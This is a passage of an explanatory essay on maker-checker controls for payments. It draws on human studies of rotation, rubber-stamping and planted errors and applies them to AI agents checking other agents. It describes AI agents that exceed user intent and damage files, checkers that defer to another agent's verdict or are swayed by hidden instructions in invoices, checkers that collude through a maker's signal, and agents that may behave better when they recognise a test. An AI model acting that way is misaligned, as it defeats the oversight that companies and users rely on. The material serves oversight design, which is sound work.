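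This arrangement still allows recruitment. If no suitable checker is available, the separate software can start a new one from a template that the company has already tested. The orchestrator may identify a skill that a case needs, but if it can specify any skill, it could steer the case to a checker of its choice. The software can prevent this by working out the required skill from the invoice itself, for example from its language or currency, and then drawing at random from all the checkers that have it. The company should have several checkers for each skill, because a draw with only one candidate isn't random.

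## Rotating the checker

Once a company has settled who picks the checker, it has to decide how long the checker stays. Rotation keeps the checker position but changes who fills it from time to time. A successor may uncover what a predecessor hid, as happened at Punjab National Bank after Shetty retired, and a checker who expects a successor may hide less. Rotation can also make favours between maker and checker less valuable, because the two may not meet again. The drawback is that the new checker knows less about the work.

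### What a favour is worth

Suppose a checker loses 1, mostly in risk, by approving a bad transfer, and the maker will give it a benefit worth 5 if it also checks the maker's next transfer. If the pair is certain to meet again, the checker has a net gain of 4. If the company draws one of 12 checkers at random for each transfer, the chance of meeting again is 1 in 12, so the expected benefit is 5/12, or about 0.42, which is less than the checker loses by approving the transfer.

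If *m* is the chance of meeting again, *b* the repayment and *c* the cost, the favour pays when:

m × b > c

Here the favour is worthwhile only if *m* is more than one in five. With only four checkers in the pool, *m* would be one in four, and the favour would be worthwhile again.

This assumes that the maker repays the favour on the next transfer or never. A checker willing to wait has a 23% chance of getting at least one of the next three transfers, which raises the expected repayment to 1.15. Over the next 12 transfers, the chance is 65%. A payments agent that drafts hundreds of transfers a month will soon be paired with every checker again, so random draws discourage favours only if checkers have difficulty getting old favours repaid. The company can make this harder by never telling the maker which checker approved a transfer. Neither random draws nor anonymity helps if the maker can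 reward the checker some other way, such as with a share of the stolen money.

### Bribing a stranger

In the late 1990s, the German government decided to rotate officials in posts exposed to corruption. *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004) tests the idea with a laboratory game, which Abbink's 1999 working paper, *Staff Rotation*, describes in detail.

In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could pay a fee of 2 talers, the experiment's currency, to offer an official a bribe of up to 9 talers. If the official accepted, the experimenter tripled the bribe, and there was a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave the firm and the official 36 talers each, and a favour, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 and took 3 from each of the other 16 people in the session. An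 official could earn most in any one round by keeping the bribe and deciding honestly, so the main selfish reason to grant the favour was to attract more bribes later.

Some pairs stayed together for all 30 rounds. In the rotation version, a computer formed new pairs every round, and nobody could tell whom they were playing.

| | Fixed pairs | New pairs every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
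| Rounds in which the official chose the favour | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Rotation cut bribes by 44% and favours by two-thirds. Officials got fewer and smaller offers. They were also less likely to return a bribe with a favour, because firms had lost a way of rewarding them. In fixed pairs, a firm offered 3.43 talers more after a favour than after an honest decision, compared with 1.20 talers more when the pairs changed.

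The computer formed the new pairs within groups of three firms and three officials, although the players did not know this. A firm met the same official in about one round out of three. With repeat meetings this common, corruption probably fell because the players couldn't recognize each other, so a company that rotates its checkers but lets the maker see their names should expect a smaller effect.

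The figures for fixed pairs came from 18 pairs in an earlier experiment, so Abbink did not randomly assign people to the two versions. But later experiments had similar results. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries were less likely to repay a bribe from a stranger. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to repaying bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer harmful decisions.

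None of this evidence measures the drawbacks of rotation. In the laboratory, a new official did the job exactly as well as the old one, but Abbink points out that real officials would need retraining, would know their current cases less well and might need higher salaries because they would have to cover more kinds of work.

### Loan officers who expected a successor

*Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) found that loan officers at a large multinational bank in Argentina reported more bad news, and reported it more accurately, when they expected somebody else to take over. The numbers that follow are from the paper's 2008 draft.

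Each loan officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated the firm every month, with 1 being the safest rating, so a bad rating reflected poorly on the officer's own lending. The bank's policy recommended that an officer stay with a firm for at most three years, so officers could anticipate a handover. The chance of a handover was below 5% a month for the first two and a half years, then rose above 15% a month in the three months before the three-year mark.

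The data covered 1,248 firms and 100 loan officers. To separate the officer's honesty from the firm's health, Hertzberg and colleagues compared each rating with those that other banks gave the same firm in the same month. If the firm's health was really declining, the other banks' ratings should have worsened too.

After allowing for the other banks' ratings, a firm rated 2 at the end of the officer's first year was about 20 percentage points more likely to default than a firm rated 1. By the end of the second year there was no difference, because officers had kept rating failing firms as safe. By the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, the difference was 28 points. Average ratings also worsened during that year, so the ratings became more accurate because officers reported bad news they had been withholding.

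Officers who ended up keeping their firms after the third year showed the same pattern, so expecting a successor was enough to produce it. Ratings that a computer calculated from accounts and repayment records did not show it.

Career consequences may explain why the officers behaved this way. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms. If a successor exposed the problem instead, the first officer's career suffered two to four times as much damage. A successor who reported bad news within six months of taking over suffered no harm. Most of the bad news came out before the handover, when downgrades were ten times as likely as afterwards.

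The study can't show whether three years is the best interval, because the bank used only one. It also concerns people who reported on loans they had helped to make, and a checker doesn't normally help with the work it checks. The study applies most directly to a checker with earlier approvals to defend, such as someone who has approved ten invoices from a nonexistent supplier and so has a reason not to notice the problem on the eleventh.

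### When nobody can tell who was at fault

Rotating loan officers made lending worse at an Indian bank. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) examined 43,771 crop loans, with a median of about $450, that 44 officers made at 14 rural branches. Farmers had to repay the whole loan after 12 months, and officers normally moved to another branch after about three years, so a loan from an officer's final year at a branch would usually fall due under a successor.

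Defaults began to rise with loans made in the officer's 27th month. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier loans, rising to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. A default meant missing the due date. Borrowers missed it on 63% of all loans, though many paid later.

The bank had little hard information, meaning facts others can verify. The farmers had no accounts or tax returns, so an officer had to judge whether a borrower was honest and had relatives who would help in a bad year. If a loan failed, the bank could not tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower carelessly or the second had neglected to follow up, so neither had much reason to make an effort.

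Loans that should have passed to a successor did worse even when the first officer unexpectedly stayed on. That points to carelessness by officers who thought they were about to leave, rather than to successors who were still learning the job. Defaults also rose with the time a loan spent under the successor, which is weaker evidence that successors neglected inherited loans.

Where hard information did exist, rotation had the good effect that Hertzberg and colleagues found. Officers near the end of their terms were less likely to lend to borrowers whose earlier defaults appeared in the bank's own records, and so avoided mistakes that a successor could prove.

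Differences in career incentives between the two banks may also matter. At the Indian bank, promotion depended mostly on years of service, while in Argentina an officer could lose part of a portfolio because of a downgrade. Indian officers may therefore have had less to fear from a successor, whatever the records showed.

A company that rotates its checkers should make approvals verifiable by requiring each checker to record which contract it opened and which account number it found there, so that a successor can repeat the check. If a checker records only "approved", the successor can't tell whether a mistaken approval followed a careful check or no check at all. The company also needs to be able to trace each approval to the checker who gave it, even if the loss appears months later.

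Keeping the handover date uncertain may help. Among the Indian loans that passed from one officer to another, defaults were less common when the first officer left early than when they served a full term. An officer who doesn't know when they will be moved can't plan to neglect the last few months' work. Bhowal and colleagues did not know why the bank moved some officers early, so they treat this comparison as suggestive.

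### New auditors and lost knowledge

Regulators have long argued about rotation in auditing, where a company can change either the lead partner or the whole audit firm. US rules require a new lead partner at least every five years. The European Union requires a new partner after at most seven years and normally a new firm after ten, although member states can allow extensions.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied US public companies from 2008 to 2014 and found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little evidence that a new partner's fresh perspective improved them. After a change of partner, audits took more hours while fees fell, so audit firms seem to have paid for the new partner's learning themselves. Some firms prepared by having the next partner shadow the current one, which preserves knowledge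 but may also pass on the old partner's assumptions.

CFO Dive also reports that companies in this study announced corrections to their accounts more often in the two years after a rotation, although misstatements did not become more common. New partners may have been finding old errors. The same article describes another study, led by Whited, that found some evidence of more material misstatements in the first year or years under a new partner. If so, the harm from the new partner's unfamiliarity with the company outweighed the benefit of a new perspective.

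Changing the firm has a clearer effect on what auditors look at. European auditors have to list the matters that needed the most attention, such as the value of a recent acquisition. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, compared these lists from year to year in 6,103 annual reports from 29 countries. The topics changed considerably when a new firm took over but only slightly when a new partner from the same firm did. Federsel suggests this is because firms standardize their audits and replace senior staff gradually, so a new partner inherits much of the old approach.

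An audit that covers a different list of topics isn't necessarily a better one. Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975, which gives researchers a longer period to study. Zanella's *The Dark Side of the Audit Firm Rotation Rule* describes research by Cameran and colleagues in which changing firms raised fees but did not appear to improve quality. According to Federsel, another Italian study, by Horton and colleagues, found that audits improved after a change of partner but not after a change of firm.

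The end of an auditor's term can also be a weak point, as it was for the Indian loan officers. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality in Italy where the partner had a shorter time to serve. Their explanations include that such partners have less to gain from the work and that predecessors do not pass on enough tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down. Frequent rotation makes both problems more common.

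### Compulsory leave

Requiring the checker to take a holiday gives a company some of the benefit of a successor without losing the regular checker's knowledge. A fraud that needs daily attention, such as one that depends on intercepting a supplier's complaints, may collapse when somebody else opens the post for two weeks. But a holiday does little to discourage favours, since the maker and checker know they will soon be working together again.

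The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, groups compulsory leave with job rotation in its statistics. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $65,000 at organizations that used either measure and $128,000 at those that used neither. The median fraud lasted 8 months with such a policy and 12 without. ACFE also lists refusal to take holidays as a warning sign, and the median loss in those cases was $250,000.

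These are correlations, and there are good reasons to doubt that leave and rotation explain the whole difference. Only 27% of the organizations had such a policy, and it was four times as common at those with at least 100 employees as at smaller ones. Larger organizations usually had more of the other controls too, and all 18 controls in ACFE's survey were associated with lower losses. Even a code of conduct was associated with a 50% lower median loss, which the document alone is unlikely to explain. The cases also include only discovered frauds.

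### What changes when an AI checker rotates

The evidence on rotation so far comes from people. A new loan officer or auditor is a different person with a different memory, but a new AI checker may share the old one's model, its memory or both. The points below about AI agents are therefore reasoning rather than findings, except where they draw on the earlier tests of how models' errors overlap and how reviewers treat past partners.

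The smallest change is to restart the same model with a fresh context. This clears anything the checker picked up while working, such as a hidden instruction in a forged invoice or a long series of messages from a persuasive maker. It also clears any record of past favours, which should reduce the extra leniency that critics showed good partners in the peer-preservation experiments.

A reset is incomplete if the agent can still read its old notes. If a checker saves "payments agent is reliable, no need to open contracts" to a file, every later version will receive that advice. Clearing only the conversation would then leave the new checker relying on the old one's judgment.

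Deleting everything also removes information the new checker could use. The old checker may have known that a supplier had changed its bank account twice this year, or that the maker had already submitted an invoice under another number. The new checker would consider each transfer as if it were the first. Worse, a maker could wait for the reset and resubmit a transfer that the old checker had refused.

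The company can reduce this loss by having its payment software store past refusals, account changes and the documents behind each approval, and pass them to the next checker. The software should leave out the old checker's opinions of the maker. Some tacit knowledge will still be lost, such as a sense that a supplier's invoices have started to look odd, and nobody can estimate how much from the human studies.

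Replacing one copy of a model with another does no more than resetting the first if neither copy has memories of its own. The new copy has the same dispositions and blind spots, just as a new audit partner inherits much of the firm's approach. If three of the company's 12 checkers are compromised because of something in their contexts, a reset can fix them, but it can't fix a flaw in the model itself.

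Switching to another model family changes more, though perhaps less than the company hopes. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors overlap only somewhat less between families than within them. The new model may also be a worse checker, and the company has to measure its miss rate again.

Switching to an equally good model doesn't automatically reduce mistakes. Suppose 1,000 suppliers each use a different trick to overcharge the company every month, and each checker always responds to the same trick in the same way. The first checker misses 10% of the tricks, so 100 work. The company then switches to a model that also misses 10% and whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 with the first checker's. By the earlier formula, the new checker misses 32.5% of the tricks that fooled the old one, or about 33 of the 100. It stops the other 67 or so but misses about as many that the old one caught,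 so 100 tricks still work.

However, the new checker still misses 100 tricks in all, so about 67 that the old checker used to catch now work. The company gains only if its software records what the old checker refused and keeps blocking it. Then only the 33 tricks that both models miss still work. If the new checker were a copy of the first model, all 100 would still work.

The same arithmetic is a reason for the new checker to review old approvals. Otherwise it would find only the frauds that continued after the change of model, and would miss any one-off thefts the first checker had approved. The company could have it re-examine a random sample of the previous month's approvals from the original documents, without seeing the old verdicts.

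The successor's review of earlier work may matter more for AI agents than for people. In Argentina, much of the benefit of rotation came before the handover, because officers feared what a successor would reveal. An AI checker may not care about exposure, and the studies of human careers give no reason to assume it does. If it doesn't, announcing a rotation in advance achieves little, and the company has to rely on what the successor finds.

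A company can run two AI agents at once, which is a practical advantage they have over auditors. Before a switch, the new model could judge the same transfers as the old one for a few weeks, with only the old model's verdicts taking effect. The company would learn where the two disagree before relying on the new one. As in any independent check, the new model should not have access to the old one's verdicts.

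The company could also copy compulsory leave. It would keep its usual checker, which knows the suppliers and past cases, but at unpredictable times it would give a week's transfers to a model from another family. The company would then regularly get a second opinion from a model with somewhat different blind spots. To measure whether this catches enough to justify the cost, the company could plant bad transfers in both the ordinary weeks and the substitute's weeks.

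## Checkers that approve without checking

A checker can be honest, separate from the maker and new to the job, and still rubber-stamp transfers, which means approving them without an examination that could have led to refusal. The causes are usually ordinary. Bad transfers are rare, and the checker has many good ones to get through. The maker and the checker may each rely on the other to be careful, much as the coders in the sepsis teams left problems to one another. A checker who hears the maker's explanation first, as nurses do in most double-checks, also tends to see what the explanation describes.

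### Rare errors

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues first measured this, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

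Specialists have the same problem in their daily work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read only the 100 mammograms in one sitting, so that half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, seven were found by all six radiologists in the later session. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists probably had more reason to be careful when they thought the patients were real.

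*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted stronger evidence before reporting one, but rarity had no consistent effect on how well they could tell targets from other items. Professionals were no more resistant to this shift than novices. The smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

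A checker is partly right to want stronger evidence when bad transfers are rare. Suppose half of all bad transfers and 1% of good ones come with an odd-looking invoice. If 10% of transfers are bad, one with an odd-looking invoice has an 85% chance of being bad. If only one in 1,000 is bad, the chance is about 5%. The checker should be less alarmed in the second case, but should still refuse if the threshold for refusing is about 1%, as in the earlier example of a $10,000 loss. However, a checker who has seen 20 odd invoices turn out fine may well approve the next one.

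The effect also makes test results misleading. A company that tests its checkers on a batch in which half the transfers are bad may measure a miss rate of 12% for people who miss 30% of bad transfers in normal work. These experiments tested people looking at images, though, and a language model reading invoices may respond to rarity differently.

### Hundreds of permission prompts

Coding agents provide a lot of evidence about volume because many of them ask the user for permission before running a command, which makes the agent the maker and the user the checker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

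A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are rubber-stamping. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect checker still approves 99.9% of commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. This is better evidence that they approve commands without checking, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to measure users' attention. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the problem, since most testers missed the command even early in a session.

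An automated check, in which a model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. In this test, a tired human would have added little as a second checker. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

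People did better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions as they came up allowed 40% of those that went beyond the agent's task. The experiment used seven such actions rather than one dangerous command, which may have kept people more alert.

Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let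 the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person to approve more actions can make a system less safe. Suppose a company has 300 transfers a day, ten of them bad. A reviewer who checks all 300 might catch 20% of the bad ones, or two. If software passes on only the 30 it rates riskiest, including seven bad ones, and the reviewer catches 60% of those seven, the company stops about four. These percentages are invented, and the benefit depends on how well the software picks out the risky transfers.

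An automated checker may not get tired, but an agent's account of its own work can still mislead it. Anthropic's checker sees the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' results. Including these made the checker worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Even without them, it missed 17% of 52 real cases of this. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, sometimes because the user had approved something similar earlier.

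### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Instead, it paid off the whole $894 million loan three years early, according to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022).

The trial court's findings of February 2021 explain how this happened. Citibank required three people for such a payment: a maker and a checker, who both worked for a contractor in India, and a senior manager in the United States who gave final approval. To pay the interest, they had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the loan in full, then fill in three fields on the screen to divert the principal to an internal account at the bank. They filled in only one because they all believed that was enough, although the bank's manual required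 all three fields.

The email asking the manager for final approval said that the principal was going to the internal account, and the manager approved the payment. The software then warned that money was about to leave the bank but did not show the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave, the warning gave no reason to stop. Staff discovered the mistake the next day.

More attention might not have helped, because each person could have studied the screen carefully and found exactly what they expected. They had the same blind spot on this payment, and a fourth person with the same training would probably have approved it too. They needed to see the total about to leave the bank, which anyone could have compared with $7.8 million.

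Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers did not. The trial court let them keep about $500 million. An appeals court ruled in September 2022 that Citibank was entitled to get it back.

### Fifteen zeros

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, points out that this was more than one and a half times the combined value of the companies in the S&P 500.

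An employee was entering the payment, which was for an account in Brazil, by hand in a system the bank rarely used. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, and the employee did not delete them, according to The Daily Hodl's *Third-Largest US Bank Adds $81,000,000,000,000 To Customer’s Account Balance* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. A second employee, whose job was to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next day, also missed the error (Fortune, 2025).

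The checker needed no expertise to see that $81 trillion was wrong. The most likely explanation is that neither employee really read the amount, although the published accounts don't establish this. Retyping the amount from the customer's request, as the FFIEC recommended for wire transfers, would probably have exposed the error, and so would a simple software limit on the amount.

A third employee caught the mistake 90 minutes after the bank had posted the payment. This person had noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and so was working from a different record than the first two. Citi said that it could not have executed a payment of that size, and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving the bank. Those safeguards may help explain the mistake, because employees who know that software will stop an absurd payment have less reason to look for one.

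An internal report listed ten cases that year, down from 13 the year before, in which Citigroup had processed a wrong amount of at least $1 billion and then recovered the money.

### Agents that follow other agents

AI agents that supervise other agents also tend to accept what they receive. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* with a benchmark called RI-Bench. They ran eight models through 12,392 episodes based on the records of a machine-learning conference, the US Supreme Court and UK parliamentary committees. In each setting, they altered the material a senior agent received and measured its response.

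In the conference task, an agent acting as area chair read a paper, its reviews and the authors' reply, then recommended whether to accept the paper. A second agent, the program chair, received the recommendation and the same documents, then made the final decision. In the hardest version, three vague reviews opposed the conference's real decision and one detailed review supported it.

The program chair's decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Xie and colleagues then repeated the task but told the program chair to decide independently and to override any recommendation based only on a vote count. The decision still matched the recommendation in 891 of 939 cases, and one model accounted for 28 of the 48 exceptions.

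These figures suggest rubber-stamping but don't prove it. Two agents that read the same paper and reviews may independently reach the same decision, even a mistaken one. To distinguish independent agreement from rubber-stamping, Xie and colleagues would have had to reverse the area chair's recommendation, leave everything else the same, and see whether the program chair's decision changed.

They did run this kind of test on the reviews. The program chair sided with the three vague reviews in 48% of cases, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. But agents that saw only the paper still went against the conference's real decision 31% of the time, so the reviews account for only about 17 points of the 48%. The instruction to decide independently reduced the 48% to 28%. However, it also reduced how often the program chair sided with the majority from 99% to 91% in a version where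 the majority had written the detailed reviews and supported the real decision, so some of the apparent independence was just a greater tendency to disagree.

In the court task, the researchers put a false statement about the case's history into one lawyer's argument but left the official record correct. Only 2.9% of rulings repeated the false statement as fact. The agents may have checked the record, but they may also have remembered the cases from training, and such memory would not help with a company's private invoices.

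Most rulings did not point out the error either. Without special instructions, 9% of them corrected it openly, and reminding the judge of its duties raised that share to 25%. A payments checker that silently uses the right account number protects that transfer, but the company never learns that somebody tried to change the number.

Agents did worse at passing on doubts. In the parliamentary task, witnesses attached two limitations, such as a small sample, to a claim. Reports that cited the claim left out both limitations 47% of the time, or 33% when the instructions spelled out the agent's duties. The exact rates are uncertain because three people who labelled a sample of the reports disagreed widely about what counted as an omission. A payments orchestrator might similarly shorten "the account matches, but I could open only the first page of the contract" to "the account matches".

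The median agent in RI-Bench opened every file it had, so a log showing that a checker opened the invoice and the contract does not prove that the documents affected its verdict. The company can test this by giving two fresh copies of the checker the same bad transfer, one with a reassuring note from the maker and one without. If the copies with the note approve more often over many such pairs, the checker is giving the note too much weight.

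### Planting errors

A planted error is a known bad case that a company gives a checker to measure its miss rate. Airports routinely do this through threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot the threat learn at once that it was artificial, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

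Planted errors can also make people search better, by making targets seem less rare. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. Students found more of these rare Ts when the researchers added trials that always contained a T and were followed by feedback. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

This benefit may be smaller in practice. The students saw 50 planted targets among 250 ordinary trials, a far higher rate than a payments company could tolerate. When students searched for both Ts and Os, planting mostly Ts did little to help them find Os. A company that plants only inflated amounts might train its human checkers to overlook changed account numbers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

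The miss rate is worth measuring even if the planted errors don't improve it. The cases have to look like real work, because an agent may behave better when it recognizes a test. The payment software needs a record of which transfers are planted so that it can stop any that the checker approves, but neither the maker nor the orchestrator should have access to that record.

### Paying the checker to look

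David Rahman's 2012 paper *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* addresses how to give monitors an incentive to look. When workers nearly always behave, a monitor who reports that all is well without looking saves effort and is nearly always right. A second monitor hired to watch the first would have the same incentive not to look. In Rahman's solution, the employer occasionally asks the worker in secret to misbehave and rewards the monitor for reporting it. Because the employer already knows the right answer in those cases, it can tell from the report whether the monitor looked.

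A simplified version gives the size of the reward. Let *e* be the cost to the checker of examining a transfer, *π* the share of transfers with planted errors, *m* the miss rate of a checker who looks, and *R* the reward for catching a planted error. Looking is better than approving everything when:

π(1 − m)R > e

If an examination costs $2 in effort, 1% of transfers contain planted errors and the checker misses 10% of them, the reward for catching one has to be more than about $222 to make examining worthwhile. Planting errors in 5% of transfers would lower this to about $44 but waste five times as many checks.

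A checker could collect every reward by refusing everything, so the company also has to charge checkers for each good transfer they refuse. With a reward of $300, a checker who looks and refuses no good transfers earns an average of 70 cents per transfer after the cost of effort. One who refuses everything without looking earns an average of $3 minus 99% of the charge. A $3 charge reduces those earnings to 3 cents, so looking pays better.

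In Rahman's scheme, the worker knows which misconduct the employer requested and could warn the monitor. A company can avoid this by having software plant the errors without telling the maker. It is less clear what the reward would be for an AI checker. Developers could reward it for catching planted errors during training, but the model might check less carefully afterwards.

### How many planted errors are enough

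If a checker's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it catches all of *n* planted errors is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

A checker that misses 5% of errors still has a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60 planted errors, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a 5% miss rate with much confidence. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the miss rate that would give a 5% chance of a perfect score. For 60 cases, that limit is 4.9%. For larger samples, it is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

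| Planted errors, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 60 raises the limit to nearly 8%. The calculation also assumes that the planted errors are representative of real ones. Sixty versions of the same forged invoice, for example, show only how well the checker detects that forgery.

Exposing a checker that approves everything takes far fewer cases than measuring how often a checker misses errors. An attentive checker that misses 10% of errors would approve five planted errors in a row only once in 100,000 times, if its misses are independent. If the company spreads 60 planted errors evenly over its 12 checkers, each gets five, which is enough to identify any that never refuse but far too few to tell a checker that misses 5% from one that misses 20%.

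Planted errors test whether a checker is paying attention, so they can miss collusion. A checker that approves bad transfers only when the maker gives a signal can still catch every planted error, as long as none of them contains the signal.

### A checker with no record

A checker that an orchestrator has just recruited has not yet been tested on planted errors, so its miss rate is unknown.

If the company started the checker from a template it had already tested, the test results apply to the new copy. The company can test copies of the template on 3,000 planted errors in advance, which is an advantage over human checkers, who would need 50 years to see that many at five a month. But the results hold only for the same model, instructions, tools and evidence. In RI-Bench, a short list of duties made a 20-point difference in how often program chairs followed a weak majority, so an orchestrator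 that writes its own instructions for a checker could change the miss rate just as much, in either direction.

A checker that doesn't match any tested template needs its own test. If each check takes a minute, the company could run 60 copies of the checker and test it on 60 planted errors in a minute. But a checker that refuses every transfer would pass a test made up entirely of bad ones, and if models, like people, miss more errors when errors are rare, the result will overstate how many the checker catches in real use. If the company makes the errors 1% of the test, it needs 6,000 transfers, which 100 copies could check in an hour.

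Some payments can't wait that long. The company could let the untested recruit refuse a transfer, but release one only if a tested checker also approves it. The company would still benefit from any special skill the recruit has, such as reading Korean, without relying on its untested approval. Each verdict the company later confirms from other records would be evidence of the recruit's reliability, but because nearly all transfers are good, most of these verdicts would show only that it can approve a good one.
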